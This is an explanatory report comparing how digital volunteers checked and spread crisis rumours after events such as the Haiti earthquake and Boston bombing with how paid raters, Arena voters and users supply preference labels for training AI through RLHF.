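# Volunteer Verification of Crisis Rumours as a Model for Human Feedback to AI

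## Crisis rumours, digital volunteers and human feedback for AI

During earthquakes, storms and attacks, volunteers check, repeat and correct unconfirmed claims on social media. AI developers also rely on large numbers of outsiders to judge what their models write, and use these judgements to train the models and rank them against one another. In both cases, many small, quick judgements are combined into a result that strangers will act on. How similar the two cases are depends on what each person has to judge.

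After two bombs went off at the Boston Marathon in April 2013, a false story that a girl had died while running the race spread on Twitter (renamed X in 2023). *Towards Detecting Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2015) lists it among the well-known rumours of the attack. People who saw the story at the time could judge it by the message, the replies and whatever the news had reported so far. They could pass it on, ask where it came from, or do nothing.

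A preference label records which of two answers a person judged better. In one example from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs of answers, a user asks a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer gives a numbered list of things to consider and runs to 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Four annotators compared the two, each recording a preference or a tie, and they disagreed. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the dataset for this kind of disagreement.

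### What makes a claim a rumour

In this report, a rumour is a claim that circulates before anyone has confirmed it. It may prove true or false, though in everyday speech the word hints at a falsehood. Zubiaga and colleagues use a slightly fuller definition, "a circulating story of questionable veracity" that seems credible, is hard to verify, and causes some scepticism or anxiety. They also cite the psychologists DiFonzo and Bordia, who hold that rumours arise where people face ambiguity or danger and help them make sense of it. All these definitions depend on what people know at the time, so a rumour can become plain news within hours if it is confirmed.

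Zubiaga and colleagues gave their definition to a team of Swiss journalists, who read tweets from four days of August 2014, during the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, after police shot and killed Michael Brown. The journalists judged 1,185 threads, each a tweet with its replies, and marked 291 as rumours. These threads covered only 42 distinct stories, including claims that the police were about to name the officer and that a new shooting had killed a woman. Between 13 and 15 August, the number of rumour threads rose from 30 to 241, while the number of stories stayed at 17.

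Two features of Twitter shaped how such stories spread. A retweet passed another person's message on to one's own followers. Users first did this by copying the text and typing "RT" and the author's name in front of it. Twitter later added a button and showed under each message how many people had pressed it. A hashtag was a word with the # sign before it. Clicking on one brought up other messages that contained it, so people could follow an event without knowing anyone involved. Zubiaga and colleagues gathered more than 8.7 million tweets by tracking #ferguson for 17 days. They kept only English tweets with at least 100 retweets, reasoning that a doubtful claim becomes a rumour only once many people spread and discuss it. Their sample therefore leans towards claims that caught on and contains little information about those that readers ignored.

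### Crowd work that nobody commissioned

After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, hundreds of Twitter users began to verify, repeat and route information for people they had never met. The press called this crowdsourcing. Kate Starbird, who had studied and joined several volunteer groups, objected to the term in *What "Crowdsourcing" Obscures* (Starbird, 2012). She objected to the "sourcing" part, which comes from outsourcing, where a company gives outsiders a job it could do itself. Outsourcing requires someone to notice the job, define it and hand it out, and nobody did this in Haiti. The volunteers deployed themselves and did whatever they could think of. Tasks emerged from what they were already doing, and they began to coordinate with one another only as the days passed. A digital volunteer is someone who handles crisis information online in this way, unpaid and usually unasked.

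Starbird thought the word was also narrowing research. Of 43 papers at a 2011 workshop on crowdsourcing, 21 dealt only with Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and seven more with comparable systems. This kind of work is top-down, with a project owner defining the task and workers completing it for a few cents or dollars. AI developers buy preference labels in much the same way, but this model fits poorly with what happened on Twitter after the earthquake.

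To sort the varieties of crowd work, Starbird tried four questions from Malone, Laubacher and Dellarocas (2009), in *Harnessing Crowds*, who had drawn them from nearly 250 examples of people working together over the internet:

- Who does the work? Either someone in authority assigns it (hierarchy), or anyone who wishes can take it up (crowd).
- Why do they do it? For money, for love or for glory. "Love" covers enjoyment, company and the sense of serving a cause.
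- What do they do? They create something, or they decide between alternatives.
- How do they do it? Independently, or in dependence on one another.

A paid rater works within a hierarchy for money, while a person who repeats a flood warning belongs to a crowd and is more likely to be motivated by love or glory. Both make decisions. On the fourth question, Malone and colleagues use "dependent" in an unexpected sense. They count a crowd's decision as dependent when separate inputs produce one result for the whole group, as in an election, and as independent when each person may choose differently. A retweet is therefore independent even though the person sending it can see how many others have already done so, and a vote is dependent even if the voter sees nobody else's ballot. The four questions do not cover whether one person's judgement influences the next person's.

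Starbird criticised the scheme for a different reason. Volunteer groups fit several answers to each of its questions, and it could hardly distinguish self-organised work from microwork that someone had designed in advance. She proposed asking instead how people organise themselves (from above, from below or sideways) and how their small acts put information in order. She argues from examples, some of which blur this distinction between self-organised work and microwork. Volunteers set up an online map of needs in Haiti, but workers coordinated through two microwork firms eventually took over its upkeep. Another volunteer group later began training newcomers and giving them repetitive tasks. Her objection applies best to the first days of a disaster, before anyone is in charge.

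### From two answers to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference labels to adjust a model. Lambert (2025) describes it in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

1. The developer trains a language model that can follow a user's request.
2. For each of many prompts, the developer collects two answers and asks a person to pick the better one. These labels train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number.
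3. The language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely.

In the third step, the reward model rates the answers in place of the human raters, who never saw these prompts.

Labels come as choices and the reward model produces numbers, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

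$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula gives the chance that a rater prefers A as 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73 per cent. Equal scores would give 50 per cent, and a gap of 2 would give 88 per cent. Adding ten to both scores would not change the result, because the formula depends only on the gap.

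In training, each label carries a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to it. If the rater chose A, the higher-scored answer, the penalty is 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is 1.31, and the scores move further in response. Over many raters, the gap between the scores settles at a value that matches their split, so if 73 out of 100 choose A, the gap will be about 1. The formula does not include the other 27 raters' reasons for choosing B. They may have misread the question or simply liked B.

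### Paid raters, volunteers and users

Paid raters following a developer's written instructions produce most of the labels used to train the best-known models. Lambert, describing the trade from the buyer's side, explains that a data vendor organises the workforce and delivers labels in weekly batches. A small contract might last six weeks and cost around half a million dollars, and buyers often discard much of the early data because its quality is poor. AI models now supply some labels too, and academic studies find that these perform about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

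Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has the largest group of unpaid volunteer raters in AI. Its founders presented it in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) as an open platform for evaluating language models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe how it works. A visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two models picked by the site. The visitor then votes for one of the answers, declares a tie, or rejects both with a button marked "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Arena has collected more than three million votes, which it turns into model ratings with methods such as Bradley-Terry and Elo, the rating system used in chess. Although the voters are unpaid, Arena also sells an evaluation service, whose annualised revenue Constantin (2026) put at 100 million dollars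 in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*.

Volunteers also rate notes about other people's posts in Community Notes. X says contributors can add context to any post, and that a note appears publicly if enough raters "from different points of view" find it helpful. Community Notes publishes all contributions daily. According to its *contributor scores* page, a rating counts towards the rater's own standing only if it was made before the note's first verdict, so raters have one less reason to copy a known result.

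The third source is ordinary users, who press thumbs up or thumbs down, or pick between two answers a chatbot offers. Lambert notes that some companies train on this feedback and others use it only to compare models.

| | Crisis users | Community Notes raters | Leaderboard voters | Paid raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who starts the work** | The users themselves | Contributors who sign up and choose what to rate | Visitors, who write the prompt; the site picks the models | The developer, usually through a vendor |
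| **What they judge** | Whether a claim is true and worth passing on | Whether a note is helpful | Which of two anonymous answers is better | Which of two answers better fits the instructions |
| **Whether others' judgements are visible** | Yes, in retweet counts and replies | Partly: verdicts on notes, and a daily release of data | Not for the pair at hand, though the overall ranking is public | Usually not |
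| **How judgements combine** | By no set rule; each reader weighs them | By a bridging algorithm, which favours notes that usually opposed raters both approve | By a statistical rating of each model | By majority vote or average, if there is more than one label; then through a reward model |
| **Whether the truth later comes out** | Usually | Often for the post's claim; helpfulness has no outside test | Seldom | Seldom, except for questions with checkable answers |

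### When there is no right answer

The last row of the table shows the main difficulty in comparing the two activities. Most claims about a crisis have an answer that does not depend on who is asked. Hospitals, police and race organisers could in time establish whether a girl had died running the Boston Marathon, and researchers could then go back and mark every message about it as right or wrong. A few rumours can't be settled this way, such as guesses in Ferguson about why the police had fired, because motives can stay in dispute permanently.

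Nobody will ever announce which necklace answer was right. Lambert makes the same point by contrasting two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish with the question of who is president of the United States. A rater can get the president question wrong, but choosing between the poems is a matter of taste, and people's tastes differ. Zhang and colleagues found real disagreements among annotators in 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent of those in a second dataset, HelpSteer2. In the samples of these disagreements that they read, preferred length played a part in 38 and 44 per cent respectively, ambiguity in the prompt in about a fifth, and errors in the answers in 14 and 24 per cent. These attributions are judgements, on which three of the researchers agreed only moderately, but taste and ambiguity together played a much larger part than error in both datasets.

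In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) distinguish errors from differences in preference. A rater who clicks the wrong button or misreads the instructions has made an error, which better training can reduce, but a rater who likes short answers has not. The major public preference datasets either use one annotator per pair of answers or merge several labels into one, and merging treats errors and preferences alike. If three out of four raters prefer answer A, the Bradley-Terry formula fits their labels best with a score gap of 1.1, which corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of preferring A. Merging the four labels into a single vote for A would push the gap up without limit if that pair were fitted on its own. Keeping every label does not fully solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on merged and on separate labels, and both kinds favoured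 one answer about as strongly where annotators had split as where they had agreed.

Without a right answer, it is also hard to tell a careful rater from a careless one. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model an annotator who either attends to a pair of responses and answers as a random member of the population would, or flips a coin without attending to them. If 60 per cent of people prefer response A, two attentive annotators will disagree 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and an attentive annotator and a coin-flipper will disagree 50 per cent of the time. A company that checks its raters against an expert would need a great many such pairs to notice the difference, whereas one reliable report from the scene would be enough to check raters' answers about a rumour. Liu and colleagues show that testing whether raters agree with themselves can work better than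 comparing them with an expert.

Raters' standards can also change. The marathon story was still false in 2024, but Chen and colleagues found that Arena voters grew steadily harsher towards models that had not changed. In fourteen pairs of models that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent, and individual voters also became harsher over time. Their choices between the two answers were much steadier, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. This is somewhat reassuring because RLHF mostly trains on such choices.

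The two activities do overlap when a chatbot's answer contains a claim that a rater can look up, as a digital volunteer would check a report of a collapsed bridge. But the rater's label still records a comparison, and as Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often only the better of the two, and both may be wrong. A rater who must choose between two false answers cannot reject both, as a volunteer could with two false reports. Developers have also begun to use automatic tests of correctness to train models on mathematics and other checkable work, and human preferences now mostly shape style and other qualities that are hard to measure.

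## How self-deployed volunteers check and route crisis claims

When people in Port-au-Prince tweeted pleas for water in January 2010, some messages gave a street or a phone number, so a reader in Canada or Turkey could try to find out more. *The Collaborative Practices and Motivations of Online Communities* (2024) traces crowd fact-checking back to emergencies like the Haiti earthquake. *Voluntweeters* (2011) gives the closest account of how people did this after the earthquake. In it, Starbird and Palen followed a network of volunteers through their tweets and then interviewed some of them.

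### The study and its limits

Starbird and Palen's research group was promoting Tweak the Tweet, a way of writing tweets so that a computer could sort them. The writer put a set hashtag before each piece of information, such as #need before the thing needed, #loc before the place and #contact before a name or number. Two days after the earthquake in Haiti, the group began posting sample tweets every hour in English and French, hoping that people there would copy them. Only ten accounts used the format on their own behalf, four of them in Haiti. But people in other countries began to find ordinary messages and rewrite them in the format. Starbird and Palen call these people "translators".

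The researchers collected tweets from 14 to 24 January that contained #haiti and at least one of the format's hashtags. They then gathered all 292,928 public tweets that the 339 accounts behind these messages had sent between 10 January and 1 February. They sorted the formatted tweets by hand and, excluding their own, counted 2,911. Of these, 1,732 were retweets, 1,040 were translations of something a volunteer had found elsewhere, and 39 were original reports. They could not classify the other 100. Translations outnumbered original reports by about 27 to 1.

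Seventy-four accounts had translated at least one message, and the researchers tried to contact all of them that summer. Thirty-seven replied, 27 agreed to take part and 19 completed an interview by email. Seventeen of the 19 were women, and 15 lived in the United States or Canada.

The sample is narrow. The researchers found the volunteers through a format they were promoting, so people who never came across it are missing. By the summer some accounts had gone quiet and two no longer existed, and Starbird and Palen suspect that some of their owners had stopped from exhaustion. The people who answered were probably the more committed ones. Private messages and phone calls left no public trace. Nobody counted how many claims the volunteers checked or how often they got them right, so the study is good evidence of how people checked claims but not of how well they did it.

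### From a plea to a usable report

The interviews and tweets describe a chain of small jobs. Different people could do different parts, and many claims skipped some of them.

1. **Finding the claim.** Volunteers searched for #haiti and related hashtags. Two of them promoted a narrower one, #rescuemehaiti, for calls for help.
2. **Filling in missing details.** A plea with no address or phone number was hard to act on. One volunteer recalled how long people spent deciphering such messages and looking for their source.
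3. **Checking the date.** People sometimes retweeted a call to rescue someone days after it was first sent. Volunteers looked for the original date, especially on Ushahidi, an online map that displayed text messages from Haiti.
4. **Contacting someone.** They phoned or emailed the contact given in the report, or asked a volunteer who knew people in Haiti to do so.
5. **Structuring the report.** One tweet asked for food and water for children and a pregnant woman at an institute in Port-au-Prince. A volunteer rewrote it with tags for the need, name, place and source. Her version was easier to sort, but it no longer mentioned the children or the pregnancy.
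6. **Passing it on.** Volunteers addressed the report to a relief agency, a journalist or another volunteer who might be able to act. One told the researchers that "the important thing was figuring out who to send the help requests to".

An exchange on 18 January, six days after the earthquake, shows several of these jobs in about half an hour. At 10:53 a volunteer called CarolB asked another, IstanbulTWSTVL, who needed a truck, what type, and where in Clercine. At 11:04 IstanbulTWSTVL replied that the request came from near Clercine and that some UN doctors needed a ride from a named street, but did not specify the type of truck. CarolB went ahead anyway, and three minutes later she had reached someone who was supposed to send one. At 11:21 IstanbulTWSTVL wrote that a group was on its way to Clercine and nobody had been able to phone them, but a third volunteer had now posted a number. IstanbulTWSTVL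 asked whether this was solved, and at 11:27 CarolB replied that the truck had been arranged.

IstanbulTWSTVL had gathered the requests from Twitter, and CarolB knew people in Haiti. Neither needed to be an expert on trucks or medicine. The public messages end with the arrangement and do not show whether the truck arrived.

### Learning to check, and whom to trust

Starbird and Palen found that the volunteers who did this more complex work of verifying and routing had all begun by retweeting messages or copying them into the format. They often made the move through Ushahidi. A volunteer who had been tweeting reports from its map would start to check their dates, and then to call the phone numbers in them.

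Other volunteers built checking networks without planning to. One, called MelyMello, began by buying phone credit for people in Haiti with donations she collected online. Through this she got to know people with contacts on the ground, and she later used those contacts to verify reports and ask for help.

Most of these people were strangers to one another. The translators had exchanged public messages with an average of 7.7 other translators. When the researchers sent interviewees lists of the translators they had written to, a clear majority said they had not known them before the earthquake. The volunteers judged one another by what they posted, and a few days of apparently sound messages could be enough to earn a reputation. One volunteer described working alone at first, then noticing people who "seemed to have good info" and trading help with them. Another found new colleagues through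 hashtags, or when somebody she already trusted retweeted them.

As these groups formed, some moved part of their work to Skype or to Google Wave, a shared workspace that Google has since discontinued. One interviewee wanted to talk "without strangers butting in and confusing matters". Volunteers also used private messages to confront people they suspected of hoaxes. Private channels made it easier to sort out a doubtful report, but everyone else saw only the final tweet and not the reasoning behind it.

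The format gave those readers a way to judge tweets. One volunteer noticed that she took people who used it more seriously, so she began putting information into it only once she had confirmed it. Another, who had seen someone rewrite her tweet, called the new version "the correct syntax". They saw a formatted tweet as a sign that an experienced person had checked the contents. But the format didn't require checking, and anyone could add a location with a #loc tag without calling the number.

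### A formatted report that was false

Starbird's (2012) doctoral dissertation, *Crowdwork, Crisis and Convergence*, traces how volunteers handled one claim. At 15:03 on 26 January, SergeGilles, a Haitian in Haiti, tweeted that he had heard of child trafficking at Hôpital Espoir and asked UNICEF to look into it. Half an hour later, another volunteer told the US Navy's news account about "confirmed reports". A third, MarkJones, insisted he had a trusted eyewitness inside the hospital.

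Volunteers then added detail and formatting to the report without making it more reliable. They asked for map coordinates and received two different sets within minutes. MarkJones adopted the second set, which came from SergeGilles. Someone put the claim on Ushahidi, and two people rewrote it as formatted tweets. The second tweet gave the location in decimals, which looked more precise, but they match the first set of coordinates, which MarkJones had already dropped and which is more than two kilometres from SergeGilles's.

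Public doubts began only that evening, when a volunteer who had misread the report and accused a nurse of the trafficking searched the earlier tweets for the original source. Others asked for official confirmation. At 12:37 the next day, SergeGilles wrote that he had investigated the claim and that it was a rumour. Starbird wrote in her dissertation that he visited the hospital, but in a later paper, *Delivering Patients to Sacré Coeur* (Starbird, 2013), that he contacted his source. Either way, someone in Haiti settled the question, not the volunteers abroad who had been comparing tweets. Twelve hours later, another formatted tweet repeated the trafficking claim and the discarded coordinates.

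### How an improvised crowd gets organised

Starbird and Palen explain how order emerged without anyone planning it by borrowing a scheme from the disaster sociologists Kreps and Bosworth, who had studied many groups that formed in earlier disasters. The scheme has four elements: resources (people's abilities and tools), activities (what they do together), tasks (an agreed division of labour) and a domain (a recognised group with its own purpose). A group can acquire these in any order and may dissolve before it has all four.

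In the Haiti response, volunteers started with resources: a Twitter account, hashtags, the format, and a willingness to help. Joint activities followed, such as comparing tweets with entries on Ushahidi. The volunteers had started to divide the work by the time of the Clercine exchange, but only some of them ever reached a domain. A company that buys preference labels follows almost the reverse order. It has a purpose and a defined task before it has any raters, so raters begin with an instruction.

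Some of the Haiti volunteers founded Humanity Road, a non-profit that works entirely online. *Working & Sustaining the Virtual "Disaster Desk"* (Starbird and Palen, 2013) describes it from the inside, since Starbird volunteered there for more than 16 months. Soon after the earthquake, the founders had published nine "Twitter Commandments", in which they told people to find two reliable independent sources for major news and to look for addresses and specific needs. The organisation's most frequent tweet began "Verify twice. Tweet once." Volunteers start its checklist for a new disaster by asking what happened and whether it really did.

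Volunteers did not always choose their own work. When an earthquake of magnitude 6.9 struck Peru on 28 October 2011, three experienced members each picked a job without being told. One posted a tweet by a man who seemed to be near the epicentre, then corrected herself three minutes later because he was in Lima. Less experienced volunteers then joined the chat and asked what they should do, and one of the leaders began to assign searches. The chat became so crowded that people repeated some jobs and forgot others. The other leader opened a shared document with a heading for each kind of information needed, and within ten minutes seven volunteers were filling it in. Everyone could see which headings were still empty, so volunteers could again choose their own jobs without the leaders assigning each one.

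### Verificado19S sends people to look

On 19 September 2017, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck central Mexico and killed 370 people. Within hours, a group of activists, journalists and programmers began collecting and checking reports under the name Verificado19S, or "Verified 19 September". According to the Ford Foundation's *Verificado19s help from technology in the aftermath of Mexico's earthquake*, the group grew out of a WhatsApp chat among friends. One of the founders told the US radio station WFAE (2017) that they already knew and trusted one another, so they did not have to spend the first days assessing strangers, as the Haiti volunteers had. A participant told APC, an international network of civil-society groups, that more than 500 people eventually volunteered.

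Before publishing a report, the group required that the person making it had seen the damage or the need in person, or that two witnesses agreed. Fact-checkers then asked other volunteers in the area to confirm it. The Ford Foundation, which supported several of the organisations involved, does not say how many reports failed these checks.

Flores-Saviaga and Savage (2020) report in *Fighting Disaster Misinformation in Latin America* that volunteers filled in an online form to say how they wanted to help, then received small, specific tasks by tweet, such as finding out whether a shelter needed water. Quartz reported in *In both the US and Mexico, citizens led better disaster response* that some volunteers crossed the city by bicycle.

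Verificado19S also standardised its calls for help. Volunteers designed a template together on Slack, a group-chat service, and each call went out as an image showing the date, time, place, needs and a contact. People who saw the image on Facebook days later could tell it was old, whereas readers of a retweet from Haiti had to hunt for the original date. A flyer that the group shared defined "verified" as something you had seen yourself, or that at least two different people had seen themselves. By that standard, SergeGilles's first tweet about Hôpital Espoir was unverified, because he was passing on something he had heard.

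The accuracy of the results is unknown. Flores-Saviaga and Savage studied how people worked and did not test the reports against what had happened. They relied on online messages and on a survey, conducted five months later, of 356 people recruited partly in programmers' chat channels.

Verificado19S gave volunteers jobs as small as the paid ones on Mechanical Turk, which complicates a common contrast between volunteers and paid online workers. *Designing for the Deluge* (Cobb, McCarthy and colleagues, 2014), for example, argues that digital volunteering is more like open-source software development than like Mechanical Turk work. A Verificado19S volunteer sent to find out about a shelter's water supply did not choose the question and needed no special skill but, unlike an online worker, could walk in and ask.

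### What a rater can check

Contact with the scene seems to have mattered most in making checking possible. A paid rater comparing two model answers can look up some of the facts in them, but usually cannot ask the person who wrote the prompt what they wanted. The rater of the two necklace answers could not find out who the gift was for. Arena's voters write their own prompts, so they know what they wanted and can tell whether an answer helps, but this knowledge does not tell them whether its facts are right.

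Freedom to choose tasks looks less essential. Cobb and colleagues interviewed nine emergency professionals and volunteers, and all nine described verification as an important part of their work, although leaders assigned tasks in some of their groups and members chose them in others. Choice helps mainly when people know which claims they are equipped to check, because they speak the language or used to live in the town. Paid raters mostly judge the pairs of AI responses a developer gives them, so a nurse may get a question about tax law while a medical answer goes to somebody else.

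Even the volunteers rarely learned whether their work had helped. One Haiti interviewee said she would never know whether her tweets had made a difference, and the same uncertainty frustrated some of the people Cobb and colleagues interviewed. Outcomes can also be hard to establish afterwards. Starbird examined Hôpital Sacré Coeur in northern Haiti, which had 74 empty beds and no patients in the first days after the earthquake. People sent more than 600 tweets about it, and the US Coast Guard eventually flew in dozens of the injured. The organisation that ran the hospital credited social media, and Starbird thinks volunteers probably played a part, but she could not find the message that made the connection.

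Volunteers did get quick feedback on smaller matters. Someone answered the phone, a colleague replied that a truck was arranged, or the source withdrew the story. From this they learned which contacts to rely on next time. A rater who submits a preference label rarely gets comparable feedback. Arena's voters learn the models' names, but not which answer was correct. A volunteer could also hold back a doubtful report until somebody returned a call, while a rater has to judge the pair using what is on the screen or can be looked up. Choosing "tie" or "both are bad" still records a verdict and doesn't let the rater ask anyone for more information.

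## How rebroadcasting multiplies unconfirmed claims

The Haiti volunteers who phoned contacts and looked for original dates were unusual, because most people who handle a crisis claim just retweet it. In *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015) extended their Ferguson work to nine news events and counted the people involved in a sample of rumours. They found that 208 users posted the tweets that started the conversations, 3,129 replied and 53,469 retweeted. The researchers had looked for widely shared tweets, which partly explains the imbalance. Even so, rebroadcasting, or passing on another person's message by retweeting or copying it, is by far the most common visible thing a crowd does with a rumour.

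### What a retweet records

Someone who retweets a report of a collapsed bridge may believe it, may be passing it on, true or not, because a follower might need to know, or may hope that somebody nearby will check. The retweet button leaves the same record in all three cases. When people still copied messages by hand, they could type "is this true?" in front, though readers sometimes struggled to tell who had written which words. The button made the authorship clear, but at first it didn't let people add a question.

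Retweet counts are hard to interpret because people share things for different reasons. *Tweet, but Verify* (Zubiaga and Ji, 2013) examined 332 popular pictures posted during Hurricane Sandy, which hit the US east coast in October 2012. Professionals later judged 216 of them real and 116 fake. The median fake had 261 shares and the median real picture had 216, but the researchers could not tell how many people had believed the fakes and how many were enjoying a joke. One fake showed film characters pasted into the scene. A preference label is easier to interpret because the rater was answering the developer's question.

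People seldom put their doubts in writing. *Characterizing Online Rumoring Behavior Using Multi-Dimensional Signatures* (Maddock, Starbird and colleagues, 2015) sorted tweets about four false rumours from the Boston Marathon bombing by whether the writer asserted the claim, speculated, hedged, questioned it or corrected it. Of the 93,353 tweets about a girl who had supposedly died running the race, eight hedged and 112 asked a question. Another 90,841 asserted the story, and 97.6 per cent of those were retweets. Some of the people who retweeted it may have had doubts, but a plain retweet gave them no way to show it.

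### What copying removes

Copying can also separate a claim from the information a reader would need to check it. According to another Boston rumour, a man had been about to propose to his girlfriend when the bombs killed her. Less than an hour after the rumour appeared, people began attaching a photograph of a man beside an injured woman. The *Boston Globe* had published the picture with a caption describing a man comforting a victim near the finish line. Someone uploaded a new copy without the caption or any credit, and this copy helped set off a second burst of tweets.

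Claims also lose their dates easily when people repost them. One of the Sandy pictures showed soldiers guarding the Tomb of the Unknowns near Washington, supposedly during the hurricane. The photograph was genuine but a month old. Facebook (2014) found that users often uploaded the same rumour many times, and that some rumours had changed in ways that made them look more current.

Expressions of doubt can also disappear as a rumour spreads. After the FBI published photographs of the Boston suspects, some Twitter users thought that one resembled a missing student, who had nothing to do with the attack. Of the first 725 tweets about him, 520 were speculation, and one of the earliest warned that the pictures were too grainy to tell. About seven hours later, someone tweeted that the police had named him over their radio. The police had not named him, but assertions that he was a suspect soon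 outnumbered speculation, and four out of five of those assertions were retweets.

A copied claim may appear to have a new author. One sentence about Navy SEALs at the marathon with "suspicious backpacks" appeared 699 times, in identically worded tweets that appeared to be original rather than retweets. Maddock and colleagues think that a "tweet" button on a conspiracy website probably generated them. A reader who saw three of these tweets would have seen three people reporting the same thing, with no sign that they had all taken it from one page.

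### Sharing before the answer is known

Five of the nine events that Zubiaga and colleagues followed were breaking news: the Ferguson unrest, shootings in Ottawa and at the Paris magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, a siege in a Sydney café, and the crash of a Germanwings airliner in the Alps. The other four were narrower, such as a rumour that Prince would play a secret concert in Toronto. Journalists marked 2,695 tweets as rumours and grouped them into 250 stories. They recorded whether each story proved true, proved false or remained unresolved and, where they could, identified the tweet that settled it.

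The researchers then drew a random sample of 330 conversations, containing 4,842 tweets. On the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower, 233 people labelled the tweets by whether the writer supported the rumour, how certain the writer seemed and what evidence the tweet offered. A majority vote decided each label. Individual judgements matched the majority only 62 per cent of the time, so the labels are rough.

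In seven of the eight events with enough retweets to analyse, most retweets of rumour tweets passed on claims that were still unverified. The share was 55 per cent for the Ottawa shootings, 60 for Germanwings, 67 for Prince, 72 for Sydney, 73 for Ferguson, 96 for *Charlie Hebdo* and 100 for the rumours about Vladimir Putin's ten-day absence from public view. The exception was a hoax that the footballer Michael Essien had Ebola, at 31 per cent, but people were no more careful there, since the other 69 per cent of retweets passed on tweets that were wrong.

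These percentages cover only retweets of rumours, and most retweets about a crisis may concern something else. They may also overstate how often people shared a claim before anyone knew whether it was true. For 98 of the 330 conversations, the journalists knew the answer but could not find the tweet that had settled it, so these conversations appear as unverified throughout the study's timelines.

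People almost certainly do most of their sharing before a rumour is resolved. The median true rumour took about two hours to resolve and the median false one more than 14, but tweets posted before resolution received most of their retweets within minutes, and the burst faded in less than 20 minutes. The resolution times cover only the minority of stories with a known resolving tweet, so they leave out rumours that were still unresolved when data collection ended. False rumours probably take longer because one good witness can confirm a shooting, whereas showing that there was no shooting means ruling out every place where it might have happened.

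During those hours, readers had few visible signs to help them tell false rumours from true ones. Leaving aside tweets that merely commented, 89 per cent of tweets in the median false rumour offered some kind of evidence while the rumour was still unresolved, such as a link, a photograph or something a friend had said. The figure for the median true rumour was 85 per cent. Writers also sounded certain about as often in both cases. A large following was not a good guide either, because accounts with many more followers than accounts they followed tended to support rumours whether or not these later proved true. The accounts with the highest ratios were mostly news organisations.

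### How a small account reaches a large audience

The number of messages about a rumour does not show how many people could have seen it. Arif, Shanahan and colleagues (2016), in *How Information Snowballs*, studied both for rumours about the Sydney siege of December 2014, in which a gunman held 18 people in a café for 16 hours. They used three measures:

- **Volume** is the number of tweets about a rumour in a given interval, such as one minute.
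- **Potential exposure** is the sum of the follower counts of the accounts that posted those tweets. If accounts with 200, 1,000 and 50,000 followers each tweet once in the same minute, the volume is 3 and the potential exposure 51,200.
- **Derivative content** is the number of copies and near-copies that follow an original tweet. Adding up the copiers' followers gives its derivative exposure.

Potential exposure is only a rough estimate of the real audience. It triple-counts anyone who follows all three accounts, includes followers who never saw the tweet, and leaves out people who found it through a search.

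During the siege, a false rumour spread that police were raiding homes in Lakemba, a mostly Muslim suburb of Sydney. It may have begun when someone saw twenty officers arriving for a prearranged tour of the mosque. Two other rumours concerned a radio presenter, who had spoken to a hostage, and explosive belts, which did not exist. Below is a comparison of some tweets about the three rumours.

| Account and message | Followers | Copies | Correct? |
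|---|---:|---:|---|
| Sky News Australia: police are raiding homes in Lakemba | 146,022 | 137 | No |
| Australian Federal Police: those reports are incorrect | 2,569 | 480 | Yes |
| A Twitter user, repeating the police denial | 105,106 | 6 | Yes |
| Radio station 2GB: presenter is talking to a possible hostage | 14,947 | 57 | Yes |
| NewsOnTheMin: a backpack and vest are "likely a bomb" | 4,101 | 39 | No |
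| ITV News: a backpack "could contain explosives" | 522,238 | 90 | No |

Arif and colleagues call the police denial a snowball because it started with a small audience and gathered many copies. The accounts that copied it had nearly 1.9 million followers in total, counting shared followers more than once, which was more than 700 times as many as the police account had. A tweet like ITV's, with a large audience and many copies, is a giant. The repeated denial, with six copies, is a fizzle, and a tweet with few followers and few copies is babble. The researchers suggest that a fizzled denial may still help if people who see it decide not to repeat the rumour, but the data don't record such decisions.

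These cases show that follower numbers are a poor guide to how many copies a tweet will get, and that rebroadcasting can carry a false alarm, a true report or an official denial to people who have never heard of the original author. Because the cases come from one siege and the researchers chose them as illustrations, they cannot be used to estimate how common snowballs are.

### How repetition made hoaxes more believable

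To find out what helps people spot a fake, Zubiaga and Ji paid workers on Mechanical Turk to rate the Sandy tweets from 1 (not plausible) to 5 (plausible). They showed different parts of a tweet in separate tasks and averaged nine ratings for each part. In one task, workers read only the text of the first tweet to carry a picture. In another, they also saw other people's tweets about the same picture. That task covered 161 pictures, because the rest had only retweets, which added nothing new.

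Workers rated 71 per cent of the tweets with fake pictures higher when they saw the additional tweets than when they saw the text alone. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Of the tweets that the workers' average rating classed as real, 75 per cent were real when they judged the text alone and 74 per cent when they saw the additional tweets. The extra messages seem mainly to have made workers more willing to believe. But those messages also added new wording and sometimes new details, so repetition alone may not explain the higher ratings. The workers also agreed with one another only slightly on this task.

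Information about the author was more useful for catching fakes. Workers who saw tweets roughly as they appeared on Twitter wrongly accepted 39 fakes. When workers saw only the author's profile and follower numbers, they rejected 31 of those 39. But they also rejected about 45 per cent of the real pictures, so relying on the profile alone would have ruled out many genuine witnesses.

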